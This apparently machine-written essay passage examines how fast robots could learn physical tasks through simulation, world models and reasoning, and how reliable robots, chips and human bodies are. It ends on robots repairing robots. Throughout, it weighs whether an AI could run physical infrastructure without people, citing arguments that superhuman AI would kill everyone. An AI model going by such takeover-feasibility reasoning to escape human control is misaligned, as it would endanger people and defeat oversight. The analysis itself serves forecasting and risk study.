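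If we count pretraining, the premise still looks true. Half a million hours is almost five times as long as a person has been awake by the age of eighteen, and eighteen-year-olds can do far more than fold boxes and pack phones. The difference in hours spent handling things is probably larger than fivefold, because children spend many of their waking hours listening, talking or sitting still. People do need a lot of practice, and a toddler learning to walk takes thousands of steps a day and falls dozens of times. Evolution arguably gave children some pretraining as well, and nobody knows how to express that in hours.

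However, a company has to do the pretraining only once. If 10,000 robots share the result, half a million hours of data works out to 50 hours per robot. People recorded those hours while they worked, so no robot had to spend decades collecting them. Each person wearing a device could record only one hour of data per hour, but the company recorded many people at once.

The premise has weakened most for adaptation. A person can probably learn to fold a cardboard box in a few minutes, and GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data. That gap is much smaller than the one between a childhood and 100,000 years. People still seem to be better at learning from a single example. Most adults who watched someone take money out of a wallet would manage it more than 59% of the time. Neither comparison is a proper test, because Generalist didn't time any beginners on the same tasks.

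The tasks are also much simpler than a trade. Suppose an electrician's work consisted of a thousand tasks as easy as folding a box, and a robot needed an hour of data for each. One robot could gather that data in about six weeks of continuous practice, and a thousand robots could gather it in an hour. But electricians also have to work out why a circuit has failed and judge which connections will last. Some have learned which joints tend to work loose after ten years by being called back to repair them. Robots could learn this from the electricians' records, where they exist, but they would have to wait to find out how well a new kind of joint lasts.

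## Can simulation and reasoning replace physical trials?

A fleet gathers experience faster by using more bodies. In a simulation, a program can practise without a body, and good reasoning might make some practice unnecessary. Both would be most valuable for a long series of trials that must be done one after another, since a fleet helps least there.

### Practice inside a computer

A robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn to walk by trial and error. Each interaction is a sensor reading followed by a motor command. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) equates this to months of continuous operation on a physical robot, which would wear out the machine and require constant supervision. Nearly all researchers who work on robot walking therefore begin in simulation.

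Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). Even if 4,000 simulated robots ran no faster than real time, they would gather 1,000 hours of practice in 15 minutes. One physical robot would need about six weeks without a break to do the same. The simulated robots share what they learn, as a fleet of physical robots does, but they can fall over without damage.

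No virtual robot matches the physical one exactly. Engineers allow for this with domain randomisation, which means varying the physical properties at random from one run to the next. If J is again the expected total reward, the program now looks for the policy π that maximises

E_ξ[J(π, ξ)]

Here ξ stands for the properties drawn for one run, such as friction and mass, and E_ξ is the average over all draws. Suppose the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.7, but nobody has measured it. A policy trained only at 0.9 may slip, while one trained on coefficients from 0.4 to 1.2 has already been trained on similar floors.

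Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues used this method to train two kinds of humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics card (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). In simulation, they varied the robots' mass, the friction of the ground and the delay between a command and the movement, and they pushed the robots every few seconds. The policies then worked on physical robots. Another policy, trained on four processors, completed a dance of more than two minutes. They demonstrated this transfer but did not report a success rate, so we know that the method can work but not how often the robots fall.

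Engineers usually need several rounds of training a policy in simulation, testing it on the robot and correcting what the simulation got wrong. The simulation handles millions of trials, leaving only a few short ones for the physical robot. Kelly is right that checking a model against reality takes calendar time, but engineers can see within seconds that a robot can't walk.

Handling objects took far more practice. In 2019, OpenAI taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with about 13,000 years of simulated experience, which its computers generated over several months. The physical hand solved the hardest scrambles only about a fifth of the time.

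Simulation can now also train robots to move around a home. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abduweili and colleagues at Apple, 2026) describes a humanoid trained on 300 hours of simulated episodes in 1,000 computer-generated rooms. In six real homes it had never seen, it succeeded in 91% of 360 trials. The tasks included sitting on a chair, stepping sideways through a half-open door, crawling under a table and pushing a box. Nobody steered the robot to produce training data, but human experience still played a part. The movements came from a model trained on recordings of people, and another model, trained on web data, interpreted the instructions.

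### Why contact is harder than walking

*MolmoB0T* (2026) provides the best evidence that simulation can also teach robots to handle objects. The researchers trained a model, MolmoBot, on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations, in which scripted programs planned the grasps and movements. They varied the lighting, textures, camera positions and friction in simulation, then tested the model on a physical arm, picking up objects and putting them down in four settings. It succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials, compared with 39.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data.

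Harder tasks went less well. A version of MolmoBot that specialised in doors opened a door in only two of nine trials, partly because of faulty hardware. In *AffordSim* (2026), the best policy trained only in simulation put a banana on a plate in four of ten trials, poured from a scoop in three of ten and hung a mug on a rack in one of ten. The same tasks were also hardest in simulation, so the move to real robots doesn't explain all of these failures.

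*DexSim2Real* (2026) reported that, with ordinary randomisation of the simulation, success at picking and placing fell from 93.2% in simulation to 71.5% on the robot, and success at stacking fell from 88.5% to 58.3%. When engineers used a large pretrained model to help choose what to vary, the drops shrank to 4.5 and 7.4 percentage points. Some of the simulation-to-reality gap therefore comes from how engineers use their simulators, and they can reduce it without real demonstrations.

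The rest involves contact. According to *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), most simulators treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces, because calculating how soft materials deform, or how friction changes from place to place, would take too much computing power. A walking robot can tolerate the resulting errors, because the next step can correct for a foot that lands a centimetre off, but a plug that is a millimetre off may jam.

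*ConCent* (2026) argues that global properties such as average friction matter less in these tasks than local contact, meaning where and when things touch and what each touch does to the object. That helps to explain why randomisation works better for walking. One careful gait can cope with many floors, so a single policy scores well for almost every ξ. With a tight plug, a push that is right in one case may be wrong in another. Unless the robot can sense which case it is in, the policy with the best average may do badly in every case.

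Even for movements of the whole body, simulators can give different results. In *PolySim* (2025), a policy that learned a motion in one simulator succeeded every time in a second but only 10% of the time in a third. Someone who had tested it only in the second would have thought it was ready. Training in three simulators together raised its success rate in a fourth to 100%.

Soft and loose materials take a lot of work to simulate. *VIRAL* (2025) points out that engineers can already simulate scooping rice or cutting garlic if they adjust the material's properties carefully enough. But they would have to do this for the stiffness of every garment and the friction of every oil stain, and collecting real data might be less work. *ConCent* used one real demonstration to correct the simulated contacts and then let the robot practise in simulation, which worked more reliably for insertion than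 simulated practice alone. This takes very little physical experience, but somebody still has to provide the demonstration for the task at hand.

### Learned world models

Engineers can have a neural network learn the physics of garlic instead of writing it themselves. Such a network, called a world model, learns from recordings to predict what a camera or other sensor will register next, given what it registers now and how the body moves. A robot can then test an action in the model before trying it on the real object.

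Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ropedia W0*, trained such a model on first-person video, about 10,000 hours from people and 3,000 from robots. Given a starting image, a text description, the camera's path and a moving skeleton of the hands or grippers, the model generates the video that should follow. Because people and robots can both be drawn as skeletons, one model works for both, and adding more human video improved its predictions for robots. A compressed version can keep predicting in real time for a minute. The researchers also used the model to rank robot policies and improve their plans.

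Ordinary simulators can run faster than real time, but a single copy of a model that runs in real time gains experience no faster than a robot would. The only way to save time is to run many copies at once.

*Large Video Planner* (Du, 2026) describes a model that trained on 1.4 million video clips and plans a task by generating a video of it. Du's team collected 100 new tasks from people in their everyday surroundings, such as pulling out a tissue or opening a gate. The task was completed in 59.3% of the model's videos, compared with 39.3% for the next best model. Other software then tracked the hand in a video and converted its path into commands for a robot. Robots used these commands to scoop coffee beans and tear off tape, neither of which was in the training data. The 59.3% covers only the video plans, and a robot can still fail with a good plan.

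A new robot usually needs some practice of its own as well. In *Genie Envisioner*, Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on 3,000 hours of robot recordings, then needed one hour of remote operation to teach an unfamiliar robot to fold a box, pack it and stamp it. Generalist also used about an hour of robot data per task for GEN-1. A related model in *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) was given no real demonstrations and averaged 35% on a physical arm. It outperformed the policies it was compared with, which had learned from 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task.

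A world model trained on video can learn how garlic looks when a knife goes through it, but the video doesn't show how hard the hand is pressing. The model also has little basis for predicting something that nobody has recorded.

### Levine's objection

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks developers are wrong to look for a replacement for real robot data. His essay "Sporks of AGI" argues that substitutes such as simulation, videos of people and hand-held grippers are like a spork, which is neither a good spoon nor a good fork. Each substitute resembles a working robot only in some ways, and a robot can use only the lessons that apply to both. A more capable model is better at telling substitute data from real robot data, so it carries over less from one to the other. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also makes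 it worse at noticing differences that matter. Levine still supports using such data to supplement real robot data. Quite a few readers told him the answer was obvious, but about half of them thought he was wrong.

Levine gave a deeper reason in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. A system can use experience it generates itself to rehearse and compare options, he said, but can't learn anything more about the world from it. Patel asked why robots couldn't learn from simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot knows the aim is to fly a real plane, while a model trained on both simulated and real data learns them as two separate tasks. He expects simulation to become more useful once models have learned enough from real data, as happened with language models and synthetic text. His median estimate for a robot that can run a household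 by itself was still only five years.

Some evidence supports him. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Levine co-authored, found that videos of people helped a robot model only after it had trained on sufficiently diverse robot data. Generalist's results point the other way, since its pretraining used recordings from devices that people wore and no robot data.

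The evidence on simulation is harder for him to explain. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid that learned from 100 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for one that learned from 100 real demonstrations. Simulated demonstrations were much easier to make, though, and with 800 of them success rose to 66.7%. When the researchers moved the robot or the objects to places the real demonstrations hadn't covered, the robot succeeded 69% of the time with simulated data and 23% with real data.

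MolmoBot beat a model from Physical Intelligence, Levine's company. The two models had different designs, so the researchers also used their simulated data to train a model with the same design as π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. It scored 46.5% and clearly beat π0, which suggests that the simulated data explains the better result. But the researchers built that data around a handful of tasks, including the kind they tested, while Physical Intelligence's models learn a much wider range, so the comparison doesn't show that simulation could teach that range.

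So substitutes can already match real data for picking things up and putting them down. Levine's argument about information holds up better. A simulator contains knowledge that people gained from the world, such as the laws of motion and the weight of a cup, and a world model gets its knowledge from recordings. Both can derive consequences that nobody has seen, and a robot can learn a great deal from these, but neither can supply a fact about friction unless people put it in or it follows from what they put in.

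### Trading thought for experiment

Reasoning could reduce the number of physical trials in a different way, by making better use of each one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. In If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a supplement to their book, they list ways to wait less:

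1. Realise that old observations already contain the answer.
2. Find a faster test that is about as reliable.
3. Run many fast but less reliable tests at once.
4. Combine many tests in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards.
5. Build something that runs the experiments faster, such as a bacterium that makes every drug on a list.
6. Build a device that will work whichever of the ten best guesses is right, and skip the test.

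Trials run one after another take at least k × d, where k is the number of trials and d is the length of each. Faster tests and faster equipment reduce d. Testing several questions in one round reduces k. Old data can sometimes reduce k to zero, and so can a design that works whichever guess is right.

Each method works only under certain conditions. If a quick test gives the right answer 60% of the time, the majority result of 101 independent tests will be right about 98% of the time. But if the tests share a flaw, as tests on overloaded bearings might, running more of them adds very little.

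Designing for every possible answer also soon takes a lot of work, because the number of cases multiplies with each open question. One question with ten possible answers gives ten cases to design for, and three separate questions with ten answers each give 1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. They say that nobody tested the theory on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse, and that the wait didn't slow science. The theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't, so a careful thinker could have accepted it before the eclipse.

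The dates need correcting, but the correction helps their argument. Einstein completed the theory in 1915, four years before the eclipse, not eight. Eight years before, in 1911, he had predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by half the true amount. He found and fixed this error by working out the rest of the theory, without any observation of starlight.

But the oddity in Mercury's orbit was tiny, about 43 seconds of arc per century, and astronomers needed well over a century of observations to establish it. Einstein could use the result at once because they had already made those observations. No one in 1700, however clever, could have checked his theory against Mercury, because the measurements didn't exist.

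Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. That is true, but in 1915 building a satellite would have taken much longer than waiting for an eclipse. A fast test saves time only if the equipment already exists or can be built quickly. They say engineers later gave GPS satellites one clock that used the theory and one that didn't. It was easy to allow for every outcome this way because there were only two.

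Their other example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as the result of intelligent people continuing to work on whatever is slowing them down.

The final two years show how much better tools can shorten a task. If those tools had existed at the start, the whole project might have taken only a few years. They didn't, and it took 13 years instead of 15. How much sooner a cleverer mind could have had the tools depends on how many prototypes engineers would still have had to build and test, which we can't learn from this case. Reading DNA is also unusually easy to speed up, because laboratories can read different stretches at the same time and none of them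 has to wait for an organism to grow old. Finding out whether a drug prevents dementia is much harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait while people age.

They also contrast software with space probes. Programmers release imperfect code and fix it later, because trying it out takes almost no time or money. Engineers can't do that with a probe, so they think much harder beforehand and include instruments for experiments they haven't thought of yet. This is good evidence that people can replace some trials with thought when they have to. But engineers also shake, heat and freeze a probe on the ground before launch, and they use what they learned from earlier probes' failures.

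### The limits of inference

Yudkowsky once made a much stronger claim, that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post on LessWrong by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that learning probably has mathematical limits that rule this out.

One limit comes from the data. If you know only that someone's first sibling is male and the second is female, no intelligence can work out the sex of the third. Bayes' rule, which tells us how evidence should change our beliefs, makes this exact. For two hypotheses A and B and data D,

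P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D|A) / P(D|B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after seeing the data. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second compares how probable the data were under each hypothesis. If the data were equally probable under both, the second fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, however long anyone thinks. A two-day test therefore can't distinguish between two greases that behave identically for two days but differently in the fifth year, though other knowledge might.

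But missing data can sometimes be gathered quickly. Picking out one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities takes at least ten yes-or-no answers, but a well-designed experiment may get all ten at once. Waiting is unavoidable only when the trials must follow one another or when the event that would give the answer hasn't happened yet.

The post also names computation as a limit, since an answer may follow from the data and still take too long to find. Its example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Checking every route through a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the universe is likely to last. But the example favours Yudkowsky and Soares, because mathematicians have found routes through tens of thousands of cities and proved that they are the shortest, using methods that rule out nearly all the alternatives without checking each one. The author admits that the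 comparison with scientific discovery is loose, and nobody knows the minimum computation needed to discover gravity.

The author concludes that intelligence consists mostly of patterns learned earlier, so any system that starts from nothing must learn slowly and in sequence. One commenter objected that AlphaZero had rediscovered centuries of chess theory in an afternoon. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess, so it could simulate the game perfectly, but no one can give a robot exact rules for how a greasy bolt will behave. Another commenter suggested that an AI could consider millions of hypotheses at once and act on all of them, weighted by probability. This would help the AI act sensibly while it waited for evidence, but it wouldn't show which hypothesis was true.

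A third reply, more awkward for the author, is that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, so people start life with fairly little built-in knowledge and still learn quickly. The author answered that a cell does a lot of work to turn DNA into a brain, and some of the necessary information may lie in that process. Even so, people prove that a physical system can learn much more from each example than today's AI does.

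The argument therefore counts against an AI that starts with no knowledge and must deduce everything. It is much weaker against the kind that developers are building, which has read most of what people have written and watched much of what they have filmed, and so starts with the patterns that the author says it needs.

### What an AI could know early

An AI could learn the most about the physical world before running trials where known laws and measured properties determine the answer. It could work out how a robot should keep its balance or how much weight a beam will hold, then confirm the result with a few quick tests. It could also learn from existing records. For example, it could learn how a power company's transformers fail from forty years of maintenance logs, instead of waiting decades to observe the failures.

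Other knowledge is specific to one object or place but can be learned there quickly. A simulation is unlikely to reveal how tightly to hold a particular frayed cable, or which settings suit a chip-factory machine whose behavior has drifted since its manual was written. A robot may find out by trying for minutes or hours, and a fleet of robots can investigate thousands of such details at once. Learning these details slows an AI down only when each attempt takes a long time, as it may in chip-making.

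We can learn the rest only by waiting for it to happen, including how a new alloy corrodes over twenty years, what a new drug does to people over a lifetime, and any failure that depends on a rare combination of circumstances nobody has thought to simulate. Accelerated tests can give only an early estimate.

An AI wouldn't always need to know how long a part would last. If it couldn't tell whether a new bearing would last five years or fifteen, it could keep using an old design with a long record, or replace every new bearing after two years. The second choice would mean making and fitting several times as many bearings. How practical that is for an industry depends on how often its machines already need maintenance.

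## How long do machines and human bodies keep working?

To work out how often a machine will need attention, engineers start with its failure rate, the chance that it fails in a given unit of time. They estimate this by dividing the number of failures by the total operating time, which is the inverse of the mean time between failures (MTBF). If 200 pumps run for a year and four of them fail, the rate is 4/200, or 2% per pump per year.

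When the rate, λ, is constant, its inverse is the mean time to failure. As with MTBF, the chance of running for a time t without failing is e^(−λt), and adding up that chance over all future time gives the average life:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ

If 2% of the pumps fail each year, they last 50 years on average. This method is convenient because nobody has to watch a pump for 50 years, but it is also risky. The four failures show only how pumps behave in their first year, and using the formula means assuming that a thirty-year-old pump fails no more often than a new one.

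Engineers can drop that assumption by letting the failure rate change with age. One common choice is the Weibull distribution, which the computer engineer Glenn Lockwood lists in his notes on reliability. It makes the failure rate proportional to t^(k−1), where t is the machine's age. The rate is constant when k is 1, falls with age when k is below 1, and rises with age when k is above 1. If k is 3, a machine twice as old fails four times as often.

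### A thirty-year-old who lasts 788 years

The same calculation works for people. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, put the chance that a 30-year-old American dies within a year at 0.001269, or one in 788. If that risk never changed, the person would live another 788 years on average, or 6.9 million hours. The average would be about 570 years for men and 1,300 for women. It would be highest for ten-year-olds, at more than 10,000 years.

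In fact, a thirty-year-old can expect to live 50.3 more years, according to the same tables. The inverse of the risk is also very unstable. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which covers a slightly different population in 2023, gives thirty-year-old men a risk that inverts to 480 years, about 90 fewer than in the other tables. Yet the two sources differ by less than a year on those men's life expectancy.

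The 788 years are so far off because a person's risk of death doesn't stay where it was at 30. The Gompertz law, which the actuary Benjamin Gompertz stated in 1825, gives the death rate m at age t as

m(t) = α e^(βt)

For US men between 2010 and 2019, *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* estimates α at about 0.000058 and β at about 0.085 a year. The death rate therefore doubles about every eight years (0.693/0.085). At 80 the formula gives a yearly death rate of 5.2%, close to the 5.4% risk for men in the 2024 tables. At 30 it gives less than half the actual risk, probably because so many young men die from accidents, overdoses and violence, which have little to do with ageing. Researchers disagree about whether the rise slows after 80, as *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* explains, but few people still work at that age.

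The speed of ageing has hardly changed over the centuries. *Universal patterns of aging*, a textbook chapter, reports that the time it takes for the risk of death to double is within 10% of what it was in the past, while childhood deaths and deaths from outside causes have become much rarer. In 1800 people had about a 1% chance of dying each year, or one death per 100 years lived. Much of the difference between that and the modern figure of 788 years must come from clean water, vaccines and medicine, so a modern body's low failure rate owes a good deal to outside maintenance.

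### Counting illness, sleep and meals

Death is also more like scrapping a robot than like a breakdown. A factory records a failure when a robot's wrist jams, even if a technician can free it in ten minutes. The human equivalent of such a failure is anything that stops a person from working, such as a fever or a sprained ankle.

*Disability and Death Probability Tables for Insured Workers* (Maleh, Yaw and Bosley, 2026) estimates that an American worker who turns 20 in 2026 has a 24% chance of becoming disabled before normal retirement age and a 13% chance of dying before then. Some workers will become disabled and then die, so the two figures overlap, and between 63% and 76% of these workers should reach retirement age without becoming disabled.

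Short stops are much more frequent. As a rough illustration, someone who works 2,000 hours a year might fall ill twice and get hurt once, missing three days each time. These unplanned stops would come about every four months, or every 670 working hours, and take up 3.6% of the year's working days. Planned stops are more frequent still. Most people need to sleep after about 16 hours awake and want a meal every five hours or so. If sleep takes eight hours a day, and eating and washing take two, at most 14 hours are left for work.

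The same healthy adult has a mean time to failure of 788 years if we count deaths as failures, four months if we count illnesses, and 16 hours if we count falling asleep. Comparisons between bodies and machines often mistakenly treat a person's death as equivalent to a robot's first fault.

### Arms and humanoids

Industrial robot arms have the best published reliability figures of any robot, but those figures come from the companies that sell the arms. In a press release, Elite Robots (2026) claimed a mean time between failures of 100,000 hours for the type of arm it supplied to Generalist for work on GEN-1. At a constant failure rate, such an arm would have a 92% chance of running day and night for a year without failing. A factory running a hundred of them nonstop would have a failure about every six weeks.

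To be 95% confident that the MTBF is at least 100,000 hours, the company would need to run a hundred arms for four months, or about 300,000 hours in total, without a single failure. Manufacturers often calculate these figures from the failure rates of components instead. Even if the figure is correct, a single arm might not last 100,000 hours, because its gears could wear out first. The figure is also for an arm that is bolted in place, runs on mains power and usually repeats the same few movements.

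Humanoid robots have to carry their own weight and power supply, and there is much less data about them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an eleven-month trial at a car plant in South Carolina, where the company's Figure 02 robots lifted sheet-metal parts onto a welding fixture. They worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday and loaded more than 90,000 parts. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, about as many as a full-time employee works in seven and a half months.

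The robots' forearms failed most often. Each forearm had to fit three directions of movement, a circuit board and moving cables into a small space without overheating. Figure removed the board and those cables from its next model. The company reported "minimal hardware failures" but did not say how many. According to Assembly Magazine, Figure also released no data on how well the robots met their targets, which included completing a shift without anyone having to pause or reset a robot.

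Figure can name the robot's most common point of failure, so it has presumably seen at least two failures. Two in 1,250 hours would make the MTBF 625 hours, so the true figure is unlikely to be much above 600. Ten failures would make it 125 hours, or two and a half weeks of shifts. We don't know how long a Figure 02 would have lasted, because Figure retired the whole fleet when the next model came out. BMW was satisfied enough to plan a second job for the newer model, putting parts in order for the assembly line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*.

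Figures from 2026 are larger but no more complete. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's G2 worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Even if no part failed, 140 hours would show only that the mean time between failures (MTBF) is probably above 47 hours. At a 99.9% success rate, a robot that did one task a minute would make a mistake about every 17 hours. The same article reports that Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. That would be plenty for a good estimate of its MTBF if Agility also published the number of breakdowns.

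The most useful measurement comes from the 96 AgiBot robots that practised packing phones. The fleet had one local fault every 22 minutes, or about one every 35 hours per robot. Some of those faults may have been in software, and the system was still in development. But 35 hours is close to the few days between repairs that Lee mentioned in his conversation with Cotra.

Factories want far better than that. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* notes that a factory running at 99% reliability loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million. The worker who misses nine days a year is available only 96.4% of the time, but a colleague can fill in, just as a spare robot could fill in for a broken one.

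### AI chips

Chips have almost no moving parts. Companies that train large AI models record chip failures carefully because one fault can stop thousands of chips, which share a single calculation and have to stay in step. When one fails, the whole job usually halts until software or a technician removes that chip and the job restarts from its last saved state.

When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, it used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days. DCD's *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* counts 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours. That is the rate for the whole cluster. To find the rate for one chip, we multiply the number of chips by the number of days and divide by the failures:

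16,384 × 54 / 419 ≈ 2,110 days

Each chip therefore accounted for one interruption every 5.8 years on average. This includes interruptions with causes unrelated to the chips, such as software bugs and bad network cables. Faults in the chips and their memory caused at least 256 of the 419. Counting only those 256, a chip had a fault every 9.5 years on average, which is an annual failure rate of about 11%. Many of those chips weren't lost, since a chip that causes an interruption may work normally after a restart or a repair.

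Newer clusters have fewer interruptions per chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held eight chips, which is usual, there was one interruption per chip every 9.5 years from all causes, compared with every 5.8 years for Llama 3.

Most of the improvement came from having fewer processor faults. These caused 35% of Llama 3's interruptions but only 7.4% of those in the newer job, and were about eight times rarer per chip. The engineers attribute this to fixing particular faults and removing misbehaving chips quickly. Removing a bad chip makes the cluster more reliable without making any chip last longer. Memory faults, now the leading cause of interruptions, had become only about a fifth rarer.

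Engineers have also become much better at working around failures. *ReviveMoE* (2026) mentions that Meta spent 56% of the training time for OPT-175B, an earlier model, dealing with failures. Lockwood gives 90% uptime for Llama 3, and the newer job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training. The trend is clear, although these percentages don't all measure quite the same thing.

A bigger cluster still fails more often, as does any machine with more essential parts. If each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will lose one about every 26 minutes, consistent with the estimate of under half an hour that *MCCL* (2026) cites. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes for 100,000 chips, which is one failure per chip every 5.7 years, almost the same rate as for Llama 3.

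Simple failure counts miss parts that slow down without stopping. *MCCL* calls these gray failures and describes them as harder to deal with than outright breakdowns, because they are harder to detect and can delay the other chips for thousands of steps.

None of this shows how long a chip lasts before nobody can repair it. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, equivalent to an average of 20 to 50 months between failures, and that many needed repair by the supplier. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years for the life of a chip is still the best guide, though companies sometimes retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity.

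### Two years on the seabed

People looked after all these machines. In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick sealed servers in a steel tube filled with dry nitrogen, lowered it to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left them untouched for 25 months. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, six of the 855 servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in an ordinary data centre on land.

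The submerged servers ran for a total of 1,800 server-years, or 300 years per failure, compared with about 36 years per failure for those on land. The 300-year figure overstates how long the servers would last, just as the 788-year figure does for a thirty-year-old, because two years is too short to show wear. With so few failures, the ratio between the two failure rates is also uncertain. Microsoft's *Project Natick* page gives it as eight to one, but anything from about three to one to 24 to one would be plausible.

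In Microsoft's account of the project, the researchers suggest that the difference arose mainly because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to knock the equipment while replacing parts. If they are right about the second reason, maintenance causes some of the failures in ordinary data centres.

The team planned to leave failed servers switched off and replace the whole set after about five years. At the rate Microsoft measured, about 14 of 855 servers would fail in that time, or less than 2%. Even without repairs, a sealed data centre could therefore keep nearly all its computing power for several years after a plague killed everyone, if its electricity lasted. The Natick servers drew power from Orkney's grid, which people maintain and which runs on wind, solar and some experimental sources. The servers also dated from 2018, and racks of modern AI chips use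 much more power and are harder to cool.

Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centres, told DCD that "it worked" and that her team would apply elsewhere what it had learned about vibration and conditions below sea level, but that she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. Experts quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* thought the idea had never been practical for businesses. Lowering the tube and raising it had each taken a full day of unusually calm sea. These are reasons not to put data centres underwater, but they don't change the result about reliability. A Chinese company, Highlander, has deployed a commercial underwater data centre off Hainan.

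### Bodies and machines compared

A human body uses much less power than an AI chip. An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day runs on about 116 watts, while Meta (2024) raised the power limit of its H100 chips to 700 watts each, as much as six people. At that limit, the chips that trained Llama 3 would draw 11.5 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is roughly what 100,000 people get from food. People can also work for about five hours between meals, while Lee's typical humanoid prototype runs for an hour or two per charge. Agility keeps 60 minutes of Digit's battery life in reserve so that an unexpected pause doesn't leave the robot without power in the middle of a task. A robot arm or a chip on mains power doesn't have to stop to recharge unless the power goes out.

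The table compares the figures. Those for a person's illnesses and injuries come from the rough illustration above, not from measurements, and the chip figures include interruptions from every cause.

| System | Time between interruptions | Time to permanent loss | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person aged 30 | 16 hours to sleep; about four months to illness or injury | 50 years on average | food, water, air, medicine |
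| Industrial arm (maker's claim) | 100,000 hours | no figure | mains power, technicians, parts |
| Figure 02 at BMW | probably no more than about 600 hours | unknown; retired after the trial | charging, resets, repairs |
| AgiBot robot in a fleet of 96 | 35 hours | no figure | charging, resets, repairs |
| AI chip, Llama 3 | 5.8 years per chip; three hours for the whole job | about five to seven years | power, cooling, technicians, new chips |
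| AI chip, 32,000-chip job | about 9.5 years per chip; under three hours for the whole job | about five to seven years | the same |
| Natick server | 300 years | planned replacement after five years | power and a data link; no repairs |

The human body's advantage is largest over humanoid robots. The worker in the illustration goes 670 working hours between illnesses or injuries, about 19 times as long as an AgiBot robot went between faults, and usually recovers at home without professional help. The gap may be much smaller for Figure 02, but only Figure has the data. We can't yet compare humans and humanoids over decades, because no humanoid model has been at work long enough to show how it ages.

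The human body's advantage is much smaller if we count hours of work instead of years of life. Bodies last more years partly because they spend so much of that time resting. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year from age 20 to 67 works 94,000 hours in total. An industrial arm running day and night would reach that total in less than eleven years, with about one failure in that time if Elite Robots' claim is right. A chip that lasts six years runs for about 53,000 hours, equal to 26 years of full-time work.

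Machines are already ahead of people at work they can do in one place under controlled conditions. The Natick servers ran for two years in an atmosphere that would kill a person within minutes, and more than 99% were still working at the end. People would need food, sleep and medical care to work for that long.

Machines that stay still need the least attention, but an AI that had to manage without people would also need machines that can move around and use their hands to replace servers, clear blocked pipes and splice cables. Those machines break down most often. At the AgiBot fleet's rate, a robot working 20 hours a day would have a fault every two days, or about a thousand over the five years for which Microsoft meant to leave its servers alone.

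## Can machines repair machines?

A fault every two days need not cripple a fleet of robots, provided that other robots can fix the faults quickly. Suppose a robot fails once every T working hours, and each repair takes r hours of another robot's time. Repairs then use up this share of all robot labour:

r / T

If each robot fails after 168 hours, or a week of nonstop work, and another robot takes eight hours to repair it, repairs use about 5% of the fleet's working time. The broken robot is also idle during the repair, so the fleet loses nearly another 5%. Most businesses could tolerate these losses.

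The repairers break down too. Electronic Design reported the argument that robots would need more robots to service them, and so on without end. The series is also endless in this model, but each group of repairers is much smaller than the one before. A thousand robots doing other work need 47.6 repairers, those need another 2.3, and those need another 0.1, for a total of 50 once the whole series is added up. The total is finite whenever r is smaller than T. If robots failed every eight hours, they could do nothing except repair one another.

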